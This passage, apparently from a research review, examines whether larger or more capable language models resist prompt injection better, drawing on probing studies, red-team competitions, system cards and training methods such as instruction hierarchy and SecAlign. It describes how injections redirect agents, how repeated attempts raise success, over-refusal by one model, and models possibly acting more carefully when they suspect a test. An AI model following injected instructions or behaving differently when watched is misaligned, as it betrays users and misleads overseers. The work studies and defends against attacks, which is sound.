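The low rates at the small end of the Gemma 3 range are probably due to incompetence. In a separate test, Yin and colleagues measured the quality of complete rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. Without an attack, Gemma-3-1B scored 0.23, far below the 0.51 of the simple keyword search that supplied its documents. Attacks hardly changed its score, perhaps because it was barely using the documents' contents. Qwen3-0.6B could do the task to some extent, scoring 0.55 without an attack, and attacks lowered its score to an average of 0.25.

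The larger models' scores fell further under attack. Qwen3-32B's fell by 0.47 and Gemma-3-27B's by 0.55, both from 0.72. This is partly because better rankers start with higher scores, but the proportional reduction was also greater, at 66% for Qwen3-32B compared with 55% for Qwen3-0.6B.

### Qwen models under simpler tests

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which attack success also mostly rises with size. The experiment tested five sizes of Qwen-2.5 on 480 artificial prompts, which combined 40 injected commands with six ways of framing them and two kinds of ordinary data. Accuracy here is the share of clean prompts on which the model does the right task.

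| Model | Accuracy without attack (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 75.0 | 32.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 91.7 | 37.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 100 | 37.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 100 | 47.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B (4-bit) | 100 | 42.5 |

The drop in the last row may not be an effect of size, because the 14B model was also the only one the researchers quantized. To fit it on one graphics card, they stored each weight in only 4 bits, which can change a model's behavior, and they did not test the 14B model without quantization. The drop is also small. If the prompts count as independent samples, the difference between 47.0% and 42.5% has a margin of error of about 6 points. The rise from 0.5B to 7B, almost 15 points, is harder to attribute to chance.

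*Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much steeper rise in Qwen3. The models write questions about a document and then answer them, a common way to produce training data. The researchers placed a short instruction in the middle of each passage, and a judge model decided whether the answer followed it instead of the requested task. When the instruction conflicted directly with the task, Qwen3-1.7B followed it 26% of the time, Qwen3-4B 74% and Qwen3-32B 95%.

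Alimaskina and colleagues think the smallest model stayed on task mainly because it couldn't carry out the competing instruction. Their results with easier instructions support this. When the injection only asked for a set phrase somewhere in the answer, all six models in the study complied 93% to 99% of the time. When the phrase had to replace the whole answer, Qwen3-1.7B complied 62% of the time, compared with more than 99% for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B. The small model tended to put the phrase before its normal answer, so it followed the injection only partly.

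The type of request an attacker makes can matter as much as the model's size. Compliance with a demand for a particular output format ranged from 30.6% to 97.8% across the six models but did not rise steadily with size. The steep rise under direct conflict appeared with only one of the study's five types of request.

### How models tell roles apart

These tests don't show why a model would follow text from a tool result. Ye and colleagues propose that the cause is *role confusion*, meaning that models infer who is speaking more from how the text sounds than from the role tag around it. If so, a model would give text that sounds like a user some of a user's authority, even when that text is inside a tool result.

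To test this, they built probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five role tags, such as user, tool and the model's own reasoning, so the probes could only learn what the tags did to the internal state. They then applied the probes to 200 real conversations in which they had placed user-written text inside tool tags. The probes should have classified this text as tool output if the tags had worked as intended, but they gave it a 76% to 88% probability of being user text and never more than 20% of being tool output.

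This measure also predicts whether attacks succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the researchers kept the injected command the same and varied the text around it. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the probe scored the command as least like user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it scored the command as most like user text. The probe measures the model's state before the model has written anything, so the confusion is not a by-product of an attack already under way.

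Role confusion is a plausible mechanism for premise 3, but it doesn't show that the problem gets worse with model size. Ye and colleagues probed only four models, ranging from 20 to 120 billion parameters, and did not report a trend among them.

One attack test covered six models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. A standard injection succeeded 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% of the time against each of the others. A new attack that imitates a trusted role more closely succeeded between 56% and 70% of the time against all six, so gpt-oss-120b largely lost its advantage over the smaller model.

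Ye and colleagues explain this kind of failure by distinguishing two ways to resist an injection. A model with good *role perception* ignores a command because it comes from a tool, whatever the wording. A model that relies on *attack memorization* ignores it because it resembles attacks from training. They conclude that current models rely mostly on memorization. Defensive training could then lower the attack success rate on a benchmark while leaving premise 3 largely intact, which may be why models that resist fixed attacks often fail against adaptive ones.

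Experiments by Yu and colleagues complicate this account. The researchers gave models the same command either as a request to carry out or as text to summarize, and trained probes to tell the two apart. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.92 (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation) on both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, even when the formatting cues were reversed between training and testing. The models therefore represented whether the command was an instruction or data.

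The two results are compatible because the probes test different things. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the user explained what to do with the command. Ye and colleagues tested whether a tag alone could override the style of the text. A model may correctly interpret "summarize this" and still give too little weight to a tool tag.

A model can also encode the information without using it. Yu and colleagues altered the internal signal for this distinction in Qwen-2.5-7B. Altering it in the earlier layers they tested had no effect on the model's choice of tool, but altering it in later layers reversed 82% to 98% of choices. The same signal was of little use as a defense against real AgentDojo attacks, lowering the attack success rate in the Slack suite only from 34.6% to 33.8%. A different signal, derived from runs in which attacks had succeeded or failed, lowered it to 21.2%.

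A simpler version of the probe reached perfect accuracy at some layer in every Qwen-2.5 model from 0.5B to 14B. This test is less demanding, but its results do not suggest that larger models stop representing the difference between instructions and data. If larger models are more susceptible, the reason is more likely how they use that information.

### What size alone predicts

If two models from the same family have had little training against injection, the larger one will probably have the higher attack success rate. The effect is strongest among very small models, where much of it comes from larger models being better able to carry out the attacker's instruction. In the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 rankings, attack success rates rise little above roughly 14 billion parameters, although many are already too high to rise much further.

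Differences between model families can outweigh the effect of size within one family. In tests by Yu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 27.1%, about 20 percentage points below Qwen-2.5-7B, which is nearly the same size. That gap is larger than the range across the five Qwen-2.5 models.

Google's older Flan-T5 models are an even clearer exception. Their architecture is different, with one part of the network reading the input and another writing the output. Yin and colleagues found that when the models had to choose among two or four documents, attacks succeeded on average 3.2% of the time against the 0.8B version and 3.3% against the 3B version. In the same settings, the average was about 56% for Qwen3-1.7B and 46% for Gemma-3-4B. Without an attack, the 3B Flan-T5 model ranked documents slightly better than either of them, so poor ranking ability can't explain its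 resistance. But it failed to produce valid output when asked to put a whole list in order, which limits its usefulness as an agent.

The relationship between capability and attack success can reverse when a comparison includes many model families. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as command-line agents and found a correlation of -0.28 between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Stronger models were slightly harder to attack, but with only 19 models, a correlation this weak could easily be chance.

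*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) also reports that small models were the most vulnerable, in a test of 13 models that read web pages containing injections. Attacks worked 4.2% of the time on small models, 1.2% on large ones, and 0.6% on both medium-sized and closed-source ones. The paper warns that some rates were low because a model failed to produce usable output, but that problem would probably make small models look safer than they are.

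Parameter count is therefore a poor guide when choosing between models from different developers. Within a family, replacing an 8B model with an undefended 70B one cannot be expected to improve resistance to injection, and may allow more attacks to succeed.

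## Capability and resistance among frontier models

Developers usually train frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, to resist injection before releasing them. Most of the models in the size comparisons had little such training, so those results may not apply to frontier models. The best frontier models could be the most resistant because capability helps them recognize attacks, or because developers put the most safety work into them. If capability is the cause, resistance should improve with every new generation, whoever builds it. If training is the cause, a very capable model whose developer neglected it could be as easy to redirect as a much weaker one.

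### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest in which participants attacked agents running on 22 frontier models, trying to make the agents break the rules set for their deployment. Participants made 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 (about 3.3%) caused a violation. Zou and colleagues found minimal correlation between an agent's robustness and the capability or size of its model, or the amount of computation the model used while running.

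They also turned the contest's data into a benchmark, on which attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every agent they tested. Success rates that are all so close to 100% vary too little to show much correlation with capability. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that all the models were vulnerable than that capability made no difference.

Gray Swan, a security company, later ran the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena with several AI developers and the US and British government AI safety institutes. This is the 13-model competition that CAISI also analyzed, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes its design. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking the models in 41 scenarios. The agent calls tools such as email or home automation in 18 scenarios, works on code in 15, and operates a computer through screenshots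 in 8.

Each scenario starts partway through a conversation, with one place where the attacker can insert text. The attacker sees the conversation so far and knows which action the attack must make the agent take. In most scenarios, an attack succeeds only if the agent takes that action and its final reply gives the user no sign of it. A program checks the action, and a language model scores the reply. Real attackers rarely know this much about an agent, so the organizers regard the attack success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn.

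Participants made 271,588 attempts, excluding duplicates, and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reported results leave out four warm-up scenarios. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 remaining scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

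To see whether capability explained these differences, the organizers compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of very difficult science questions. The correlation was -0.31, so models with higher scores tended to be slightly harder to attack. But the p-value was 0.3, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would appear about 30% of the time if there were no real relationship. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly -0.74 to 0.29, which includes a strong protective effect, no effect, and a modest harmful one.

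The correlation in *INFUSE* was similarly weak. Three studies have now found no reliable relationship, but none of them tested many models, and 13 or 22 data points can only establish a fairly large correlation. The tested models are also all quite capable, which makes any effect of capability harder to see. The safest reading is that capability explains little of the difference in resistance between current frontier models, though it might still matter over a wider range.

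Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi. The Claude and GPT models had notably lower attack success rates than the other families. The organizers conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more to its resistance than its capability does.

### Rankings within a family

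In the Arena results, capability appears more closely tied to resistance within model families than across them. Among Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, the attack success rate falls as capability rises, from 1.3% for Haiku, the smallest, to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite is both more capable and more resistant than the older Nova 1 Premier.

The Claude comparison is less clean than it looks. The organizers turned reasoning off for most models but not for Haiku 4.5, so Haiku and Opus ran under different conditions. The success criterion also favors Opus. Among attacks in which the model took the harmful action, Haiku's reply also passed the concealment check 41.9% of the time, Sonnet's 37.1% and Opus's 23.7%. Dividing the success rates by these shares gives the approximate rate at which each model took the harmful action at all:

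| Model | Attack success, per attempt (%) | Share of harmful actions that also passed the reply check (%) | Implied rate of harmful actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3 | 41.9 | 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 37.1 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5 | 23.7 | 2.1 |

The last column is only an estimate, because a few scenarios used just one of the two checks. Opus still did best, but it was only about a third less likely than Haiku to do what the attacker wanted, compared with a difference of more than 60% in the headline rates. Much of its advantage came from replies that revealed the attack. Such replies help a user who can still reverse the action, but they don't mean the model resisted the injection.

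The organizers also ran a more controlled test, in which they tried 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model on every model, leaving out the computer-use attacks for models that can't process images. This removes most of the differences in how hard people tried to break each model. Claude Opus 4.5 was again the most resistant, with an attack success rate of 2.5%. The highest rates were 53% for Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B and 51% for Nova 1 Premier. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant model in the live competition, had a rate of 45%.

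Attacks that beat the most resistant models also tended to work on the other models. The 44 attacks in the set that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. By contrast, none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. This suggests that resistance is at least partly a general property that some models have more of. However, participants could reuse attacks from one model on another, which may exaggerate the pattern.

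The transfer test included one model that was too new for the competition, Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks succeeded against it 16% of the time, about a third of the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But none of the attacks were designed to break Gemini 3 Pro, so the comparison probably overstates its resistance.

### When the more capable model does worse

If capability reliably protected models, it would be hard to find a developer whose better model was easier to attack. Several developers have one.

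In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5 and 8.4% of the time against GPT-5-Nano, a much smaller model of the same generation. As with the weak models of 2024, one possible explanation is that GPT-5-Nano started following injections about as often as GPT-5 but couldn't finish the attacker's task.

That explanation is much less plausible for Anthropic's recent models, all of which are good at using a browser. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic reports a test of agents that browse the web. With reasoning on and without additional safeguards, the attack success rates were as follows:

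| Model | Attack success in the browser test (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7 |

Mythos 5 is the most capable of the three, and attacks succeeded against it about 32 times as often as against Sonnet 5. Yet Anthropic writes in Sonnet 5's card that the model falls short of the Opus and Mythos models on alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior matches what its developer intends. Sonnet 5's ability to ignore injected instructions in a browser therefore appears to be fairly specific, rather than a sign that it behaves better overall.

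Mythos 5 is not generally easy to redirect. Anthropic reports in its model card that it had the best result yet on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan. A company that had seen only that benchmark might have chosen Mythos 5 to run a browser agent. Judging by the browser test, that would have been a mistake unless the company added safeguards.

In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection on the three sizes of GPT-5.6, attacks succeeded slightly more often against the larger models: 3.77% of the time against Sol, the largest, 3.32% against Terra, and 2.94% against Luna, the smallest. On Gray Swan's benchmark the order was the opposite, with Sol the most resistant. The differences in OpenAI's tests are less than a percentage point, which is too small to conclude that Luna is safer, but those tests also don't support the idea that the largest model in a family is the safest.

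### Why tests rank the same models differently

Tests like these can disagree without either being wrong, since each one samples a different part of what attackers could do.

Gray Swan's benchmark consists of attacks that people found against particular models in past competitions. A new model has an advantage on such a set, because nobody wrote the attacks for it and its developer may have trained on similar ones. Gray Swan shares attack data with the developers of the models in its competition to help them improve those models. An adaptive attack removes this advantage. CAISI's tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed that the advantage can be large.

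OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows the same effect in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts by the user to get forbidden help from a model. On one set of prompts about biological risks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the time and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of the time. OpenAI notes that attacker models had generated the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so low scores for those models were expected. The same caution applies to any injection benchmark that consists of attacks on older models.

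Attack success also depends on the agent's setting. In the Arena, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on tool-using agents, 3.1% on agents operating a computer, and 2.5% on coding agents. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 16.2% when operating a computer and 8.9% when using tools. For Opus 4.5, the rates were 1.1% and 0.6%. The organizers suggest that the coding scenarios, based on real transcripts, may have more closely resembled the models' safety training. If training covers some settings better than others, a model could do very well on a benchmark of coding and tool use but badly in a browser. This might have happened with Mythos 5, although the success rates alone can't confirm it.

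An attack's success can also depend on how the instruction reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through chat, but that attacks through tools and external content succeeded more often. A headline about "prompt injection" that refers to direct attacks is therefore weak evidence about the security of an agent that reads strangers' email.

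Companies also publish different numbers. VentureBeat compared several system cards and found that Anthropic gave attack success rates for four kinds of agent. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores but did not break them down by kind of agent or show the effect of repeated attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models but gave no absolute rates. A buyer can learn from this that Gemini 3 is more resistant than its predecessor, but not whether it is more resistant than Claude or GPT.

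### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

Some reports give the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and others the chance that at least one of several does. If every attempt has the same probability *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.5% and *k* = 15, the formula gives 7.2%. For Claude Opus 4.8, which has a single-attempt rate of 0.5%, the Opus 5 card gives a measured rate of 5.5% over 15 attempts. For Opus 5, the measured rates are 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15, compared with the 3.0% the formula predicts for 15. Rounding can't explain either gap. Even if the true single-attempt rate for Opus 4.8 were 0.45%, which rounds to 0.5%, the formula would give 6.5%.

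The likely reason is that the attempts don't all have the same chance of success. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance in one scenario out of ten and no chance in the other nine. The average chance on a single attempt is 0.5%, as before, but the average chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is only 5.4%, very close to the figure for Opus 4.8. Many of the repeated attempts are wasted, either on scenarios where nothing works or on ones where the attacker has already succeeded.

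If attempts were independent, 100 tries would raise the risk of a successful attack from 0.5% to 39%. In the example, it would stay just under 10%, because nine out of ten scenarios are safe from these attacks. But an operator whose agent does the vulnerable kind of work faces a risk of more than 99% over those 100 tries. The average is a poor guide for operators with either safe or vulnerable scenarios, and developers could help by publishing results for each scenario.

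The Arena results are even more uneven. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or about 324 for each of the 37 scenarios. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they would be expected to break the model in about 30 scenarios, but they broke it in 13. Part of the gap may exist because participants concentrated on certain scenarios, but it also fits the idea that a model can be quite secure in some situations and vulnerable in others. CAISI's repeated attacks also suggest this. The measured success rate rose from 57% to only 80% over 25 attempts, whereas 25 independent attempts at 57% would almost always include a success.

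The formula can also underestimate the danger, because it assumes that attackers learn nothing between attempts. That is true of a fixed benchmark, but a person who fails usually tries something different. In the Arena, successes against each model accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition, so the participants as a group did not run out of ideas. The rates for several models also rose noticeably, apparently after participants found a strategy that worked and began to reuse it. One participant's group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

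Attack success rates over different numbers of attempts are easy to confuse. Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Arena and GPT-6 Astra on a later Gray Swan benchmark both have a rate of 8.5%, but Gemini's is the share of single attempts that succeeded, while Astra's is the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. If attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be about 74%.

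### The newest models

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is much harder to redirect than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by every measure the company reports. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, compared with 96.23% for Sol. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. Those attacks aim at serious harm, such as stealing data or making unauthorized payments.

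The improvement was much larger in OpenAI's tests than in Gray Swan's. In OpenAI's tests, the failure rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If the formula above held exactly, the Gray Swan figures would correspond to single-attempt rates of about 2.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.6% for Astra, which differ by a factor of only 3.5. This conversion is rough because the scenarios are uneven, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Astra also had safeguards switched on for the Gray Swan test, which should have helped it.

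A more likely explanation is that OpenAI's internal test resembles the model's training. The company uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train its models and to generate the attacks for this test. Training against one attacker probably helps against others, but perhaps not by as much. The external result is therefore a better indication of how Astra would perform against unfamiliar attackers, although that benchmark contains no attacks that people designed for Astra.

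OpenAI has also published results for the smaller GPT-6 models. In October, 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, reported that GPT-6 Sol had resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks and GPT-6 Luna 95.80%. Here are the results for both generations as failure rates:

| Size | GPT-5.6: attacks that succeeded (%) | GPT-6: attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | no such model | 0.21 |
| Sol | 3.77 | 2.87 |
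| Terra | 3.32 | no such model |
| Luna | 2.94 | 4.20 |

The more capable GPT-6 models are more resistant, but in GPT-5.6 the order was reversed. If capability caused resistance, the order should not depend on the generation. Taken at face value, the table also shows Luna getting worse, but in September OpenAI described GPT-6 Luna as substantially more robust than its predecessor. The figures for GPT-6 Sol and Luna come from a separate card, and OpenAI warns that it changes its datasets and graders over time, so small differences between cards mean little. Astra's lead over the two smaller models is probably too large to be an artifact.

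The models rank differently again in another OpenAI test, in which an agent on a browsing task may find a message board with instructions to take unauthorized actions, such as disclosing private information. OpenAI classifies this as a test of how agents deal with one another, but it fits the definition of an indirect injection. In runs where the model found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the unauthorized action 52% of the time, GPT-6 Sol did so 11% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna never did. Luna is the least capable of the GPT-6 models and did as well as Astra, although it was also less likely to find the board.

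Luna's result might come more from caution than from an ability to recognize who is entitled to give instructions. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's high scores on jailbreak tests may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. A model could similarly resist injections by following fewer instructions of any kind. A utility figure for the same test would help rule this out, but system cards don't always include one.

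The strongest published result is for a product rather than a model alone. OpenAI tested dots, its always-on agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra and have a policy for when to ask the user for confirmation. In 100 runs, each agent received 500 emails, of which 166 were attacks, and none of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In a second test, an automated attacker refined its emails in response to the agent's behavior, and all 2,638 attempts failed. If those attempts were independent, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.11%.

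A score of zero against an automated attacker is impressive, but human testers had more success. They found that dots generally resisted hidden instructions but had problems with handling sensitive information and asking for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy in response, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It describes the remaining known attacks as hard to reproduce and says they typically need a lot of preparation, plus very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques.

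A new release can be more capable than the last but less robust to attack. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says OpenAI found that its more capable GPT-6.2 models, released in November, had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, and that it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. This doesn't show that GPT-6.2 is easier to redirect through injections, because jailbreaks come from the user and injections come from third parties.

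### What else changes along with capability

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of capability, and training is probably the most important other factor. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, then used it in training GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed a sixth as often on the hardest direct-injection test as the company's best model from four months earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol was no doubt also more capable, but four months of general improvement is unlikely to explain a sixfold drop when OpenAI had put so much effort into reducing these failures.

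SecurityWeek reports that the success rate of one adaptive attack in an email scenario fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained on attacks. Here too, the newer model was more capable in general, so the effects of training and capability can't be separated. Despite this training and a high GPQA score, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate in the Arena. The effectiveness of defensive training evidently varies widely, and a developer's report of having done it doesn't show that its model is secure.

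Newer models are usually more capable, but their developers have also seen more attacks, including those from public competitions. Comparisons across generations therefore tend to overstate the effect of capability by including the benefit of this experience. Comparing models released at the same time avoids this problem, but those comparisons give the least consistent results. Among the Claude 4.5 models, resistance rises with capability. Among the GPT-5.6 models, it does so on only one of two tests, and in the browser test, resistance falls as capability rises across the three Claude models.

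Safeguards outside the model can also be mistaken for resistance. Someone who tests a closed model through the developer's service can't always tell whether the model ignored an injection or a classifier caught it. Open-weight models usually have no such protection unless the tester adds it. They were generally among the less robust models in the Arena, and hidden safeguards on the closed models might explain some of the difference in robustness. The Opus 5 card avoids this problem in its browser test by reporting results without safeguards.

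Attack success rates in a public competition also depend on the attackers' effort. Participants could choose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. As a precaution, the Arena's organizers hid the models' names. Most models faced between 130 and 160 participants, and the organizers found no clear correlation between a model's number of attackers and its attack success rate. Uneven effort is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between rates of 0.5% and 8.5%, though it could easily explain one between 1.0% and 1.3%.

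Attack sets gradually become less useful as they age. Once nearly every model resists every attack in a set, the models can look equally secure even when new attacks would reveal differences between them. OpenAI has retired two of its injection tests for this reason, and its instruction hierarchy test is nearly saturated, with Astra resisting 99.99% of attacks. The benchmark from the 2025 competition has the opposite problem, because nearly all attacks succeeded.

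More capable models may also be better at noticing that they are being tested. In OpenAI's simulations of internal coding tasks, the models' reasoning showed signs of this in 2.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol, 4.8% for GPT-6 Sol and 8.8% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. According to 鲍, OpenAI also found that its newer models sometimes mistake an ordinary obstacle in a test for a prompt injection. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its measured resistance will be higher than its resistance in use, and this error would grow with capability. Nobody has measured how much this effect changes injection results.

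A better test of whether capability causes resistance would give several models of different ability the same defensive training and let equally skilled attackers adapt to each one. Chen and colleagues came closest with the Llama models, where the larger model remained easier to attack after training. No developer has published such an experiment on frontier models. Until one does, the best explanation for the high resistance of models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra is how their developers trained them, though capability may make that training more effective. When choosing a model for an agent, results from the same kind of agent, against attackers who adapted to that model, are better evidence of resistance than a high score on a general benchmark.

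## Instruction hierarchy training and reasoning time

Even if defensive training explains most of frontier models' resistance, capability could still matter indirectly, because the training may work better on stronger models or harm their performance less. Much of this training aims to teach models the instruction hierarchy.

### Levels of authority

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced instruction hierarchy training in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They ranked system messages, which come from the developer, above user messages, and user messages above tool results. An instruction is *aligned* if it fits the goals of the levels above it, and *misaligned* if it opposes those goals or is unrelated to them. A model should follow aligned instructions and ignore misaligned ones, or refuse if it can't continue without following them.

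Wallace and colleagues created examples of aligned instructions by splitting a request, such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish", into parts and placing them at different levels of the hierarchy. The model learned to give the same answer as if it had received the whole request at once. It learned to answer as if it had never seen misaligned instructions. The researchers counted every instruction in tool results as misaligned. They had another model plant instructions in search results and kept the original answer as the training target.

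Instruction hierarchy training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's robustness scores by up to 63%. It also helped against injections from tools other than the browser, even though the training data included no such injections. Describing the hierarchy in the system message was much less effective. The trained model did worse on two tests of harmless requests designed to resemble attacks, because it refused or ignored some of them. The study is now mainly of historical interest, and it couldn't show whether capability matters because it tested only one model.

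OpenAI has since given developer messages their own level, between system and user messages. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the four-level rule as a formula. Let *C*ᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level *i*, and *B*ᵢ₋₁ the set of responses that the higher levels still allow. Then:

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

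The model follows a lower-level instruction if it can still satisfy all higher-level ones, and otherwise ignores it.

Taken literally, this rule would let an agent follow an injected instruction to make a second payment, since doing so doesn't conflict with paying the user's bill. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) avoids this problem by stating that tool results supply information for the user's task but have no authority to add instructions, even when the original task remains possible. Wallace and colleagues' rule for tool results has the same effect.

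### Rewarding the answer that ignores the injection

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, use a simpler hierarchy, with the trusted request on one level and all outside data on another. They build each training example from two ordinary examples in a public dataset:

1. They take a request that comes with some data. For instance, the request is to write a program for a task, and the data describes the task, which is to check whether a number is prime.
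2. They take an unrelated request, such as a question about whether dinosaurs exist, and add it to the data.
3. They label the answer to the original request (the program) as preferred and the answer to the added request as rejected.

This method needs no human labeling because the dataset already contains both answers. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes a similar method that gets both answers by running code for two text-processing instructions.

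The model then goes through *preference optimization*, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. For an input *x* that contains an injection, a preferred answer *y*₊ and a rejected answer *y*₋, the training minimizes this loss:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(*y*₊|*x*) / π₀(*y*₊|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*₋|*x*) / π₀(*y*₋|*x*) ) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy made before training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which SecAlign sets to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The two models start out identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 25, the bracket becomes 30 and the loss falls to about 0.05.

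The rejected answer is important because an earlier defense, StruQ, only made the correct answer more likely. A language model can produce an enormous number of answers, so making one more likely has little effect on most of the others, including the one the attacker wants. The strongest attacks in the study succeeded on 97% of inputs to Llama3-8B-Instruct with no defense, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. SecAlign did not lower the quality of the model's ordinary answers.

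The same idea extends to hierarchies with more levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five and requires a larger gap between the preferred and rejected answers when the conflicting instructions are further apart in rank.

### Training against a live attacker

Guo and colleagues train GPT-5-Mini while another model keeps looking for messages that make the current version fail, whereas SecAlign's injections are fixed before training begins. Each task has an easy high-priority instruction, such as not revealing a PIN, and a short program that checks whether the response obeys it. GPT-5-Mini receives a reward for each response that passes. Because the instructions are easy to follow, a failure nearly always means that the model gave priority to the wrong instruction.

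The model's average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score on a fixed set of OpenAI's own injections rose from 44% to 100%. In the most demanding test, 127 paid red-teamers could revise their attacks after seeing the model's responses. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model (an average of 52, compared with 33). These tasks were of the same types as the training tasks, so the improvement may be smaller on other types of task.

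Science and math scores hardly changed, but the model became slightly less pleasant to use. Its win rate against o1 in chat comparisons fell from 71% to 66%, and its user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

The training data included harmless requests rewritten to look forbidden, with refusals counted as failures. When Guo and colleagues left these requests out, the model's score for accepting legitimate requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Its robustness score rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, so a developer who looked only at robustness would have picked the less useful model.

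Additional safeguards also helped less after training. Repeating the main instruction after the untrusted text, for example, made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust with little loss of capability. For the trained model, such measures brought small gains in robustness with a greater loss of capability, and some made it less robust. However, a second check on the model's output did help against adaptive attackers, reducing the red-teamers' success rate from 11.7% to 7.1%.

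### Hierarchy following in larger models

*IH-Challenge* covers only one model, so it can't show whether stronger models learn the hierarchy better. Tests that compare existing models give some indirect evidence.

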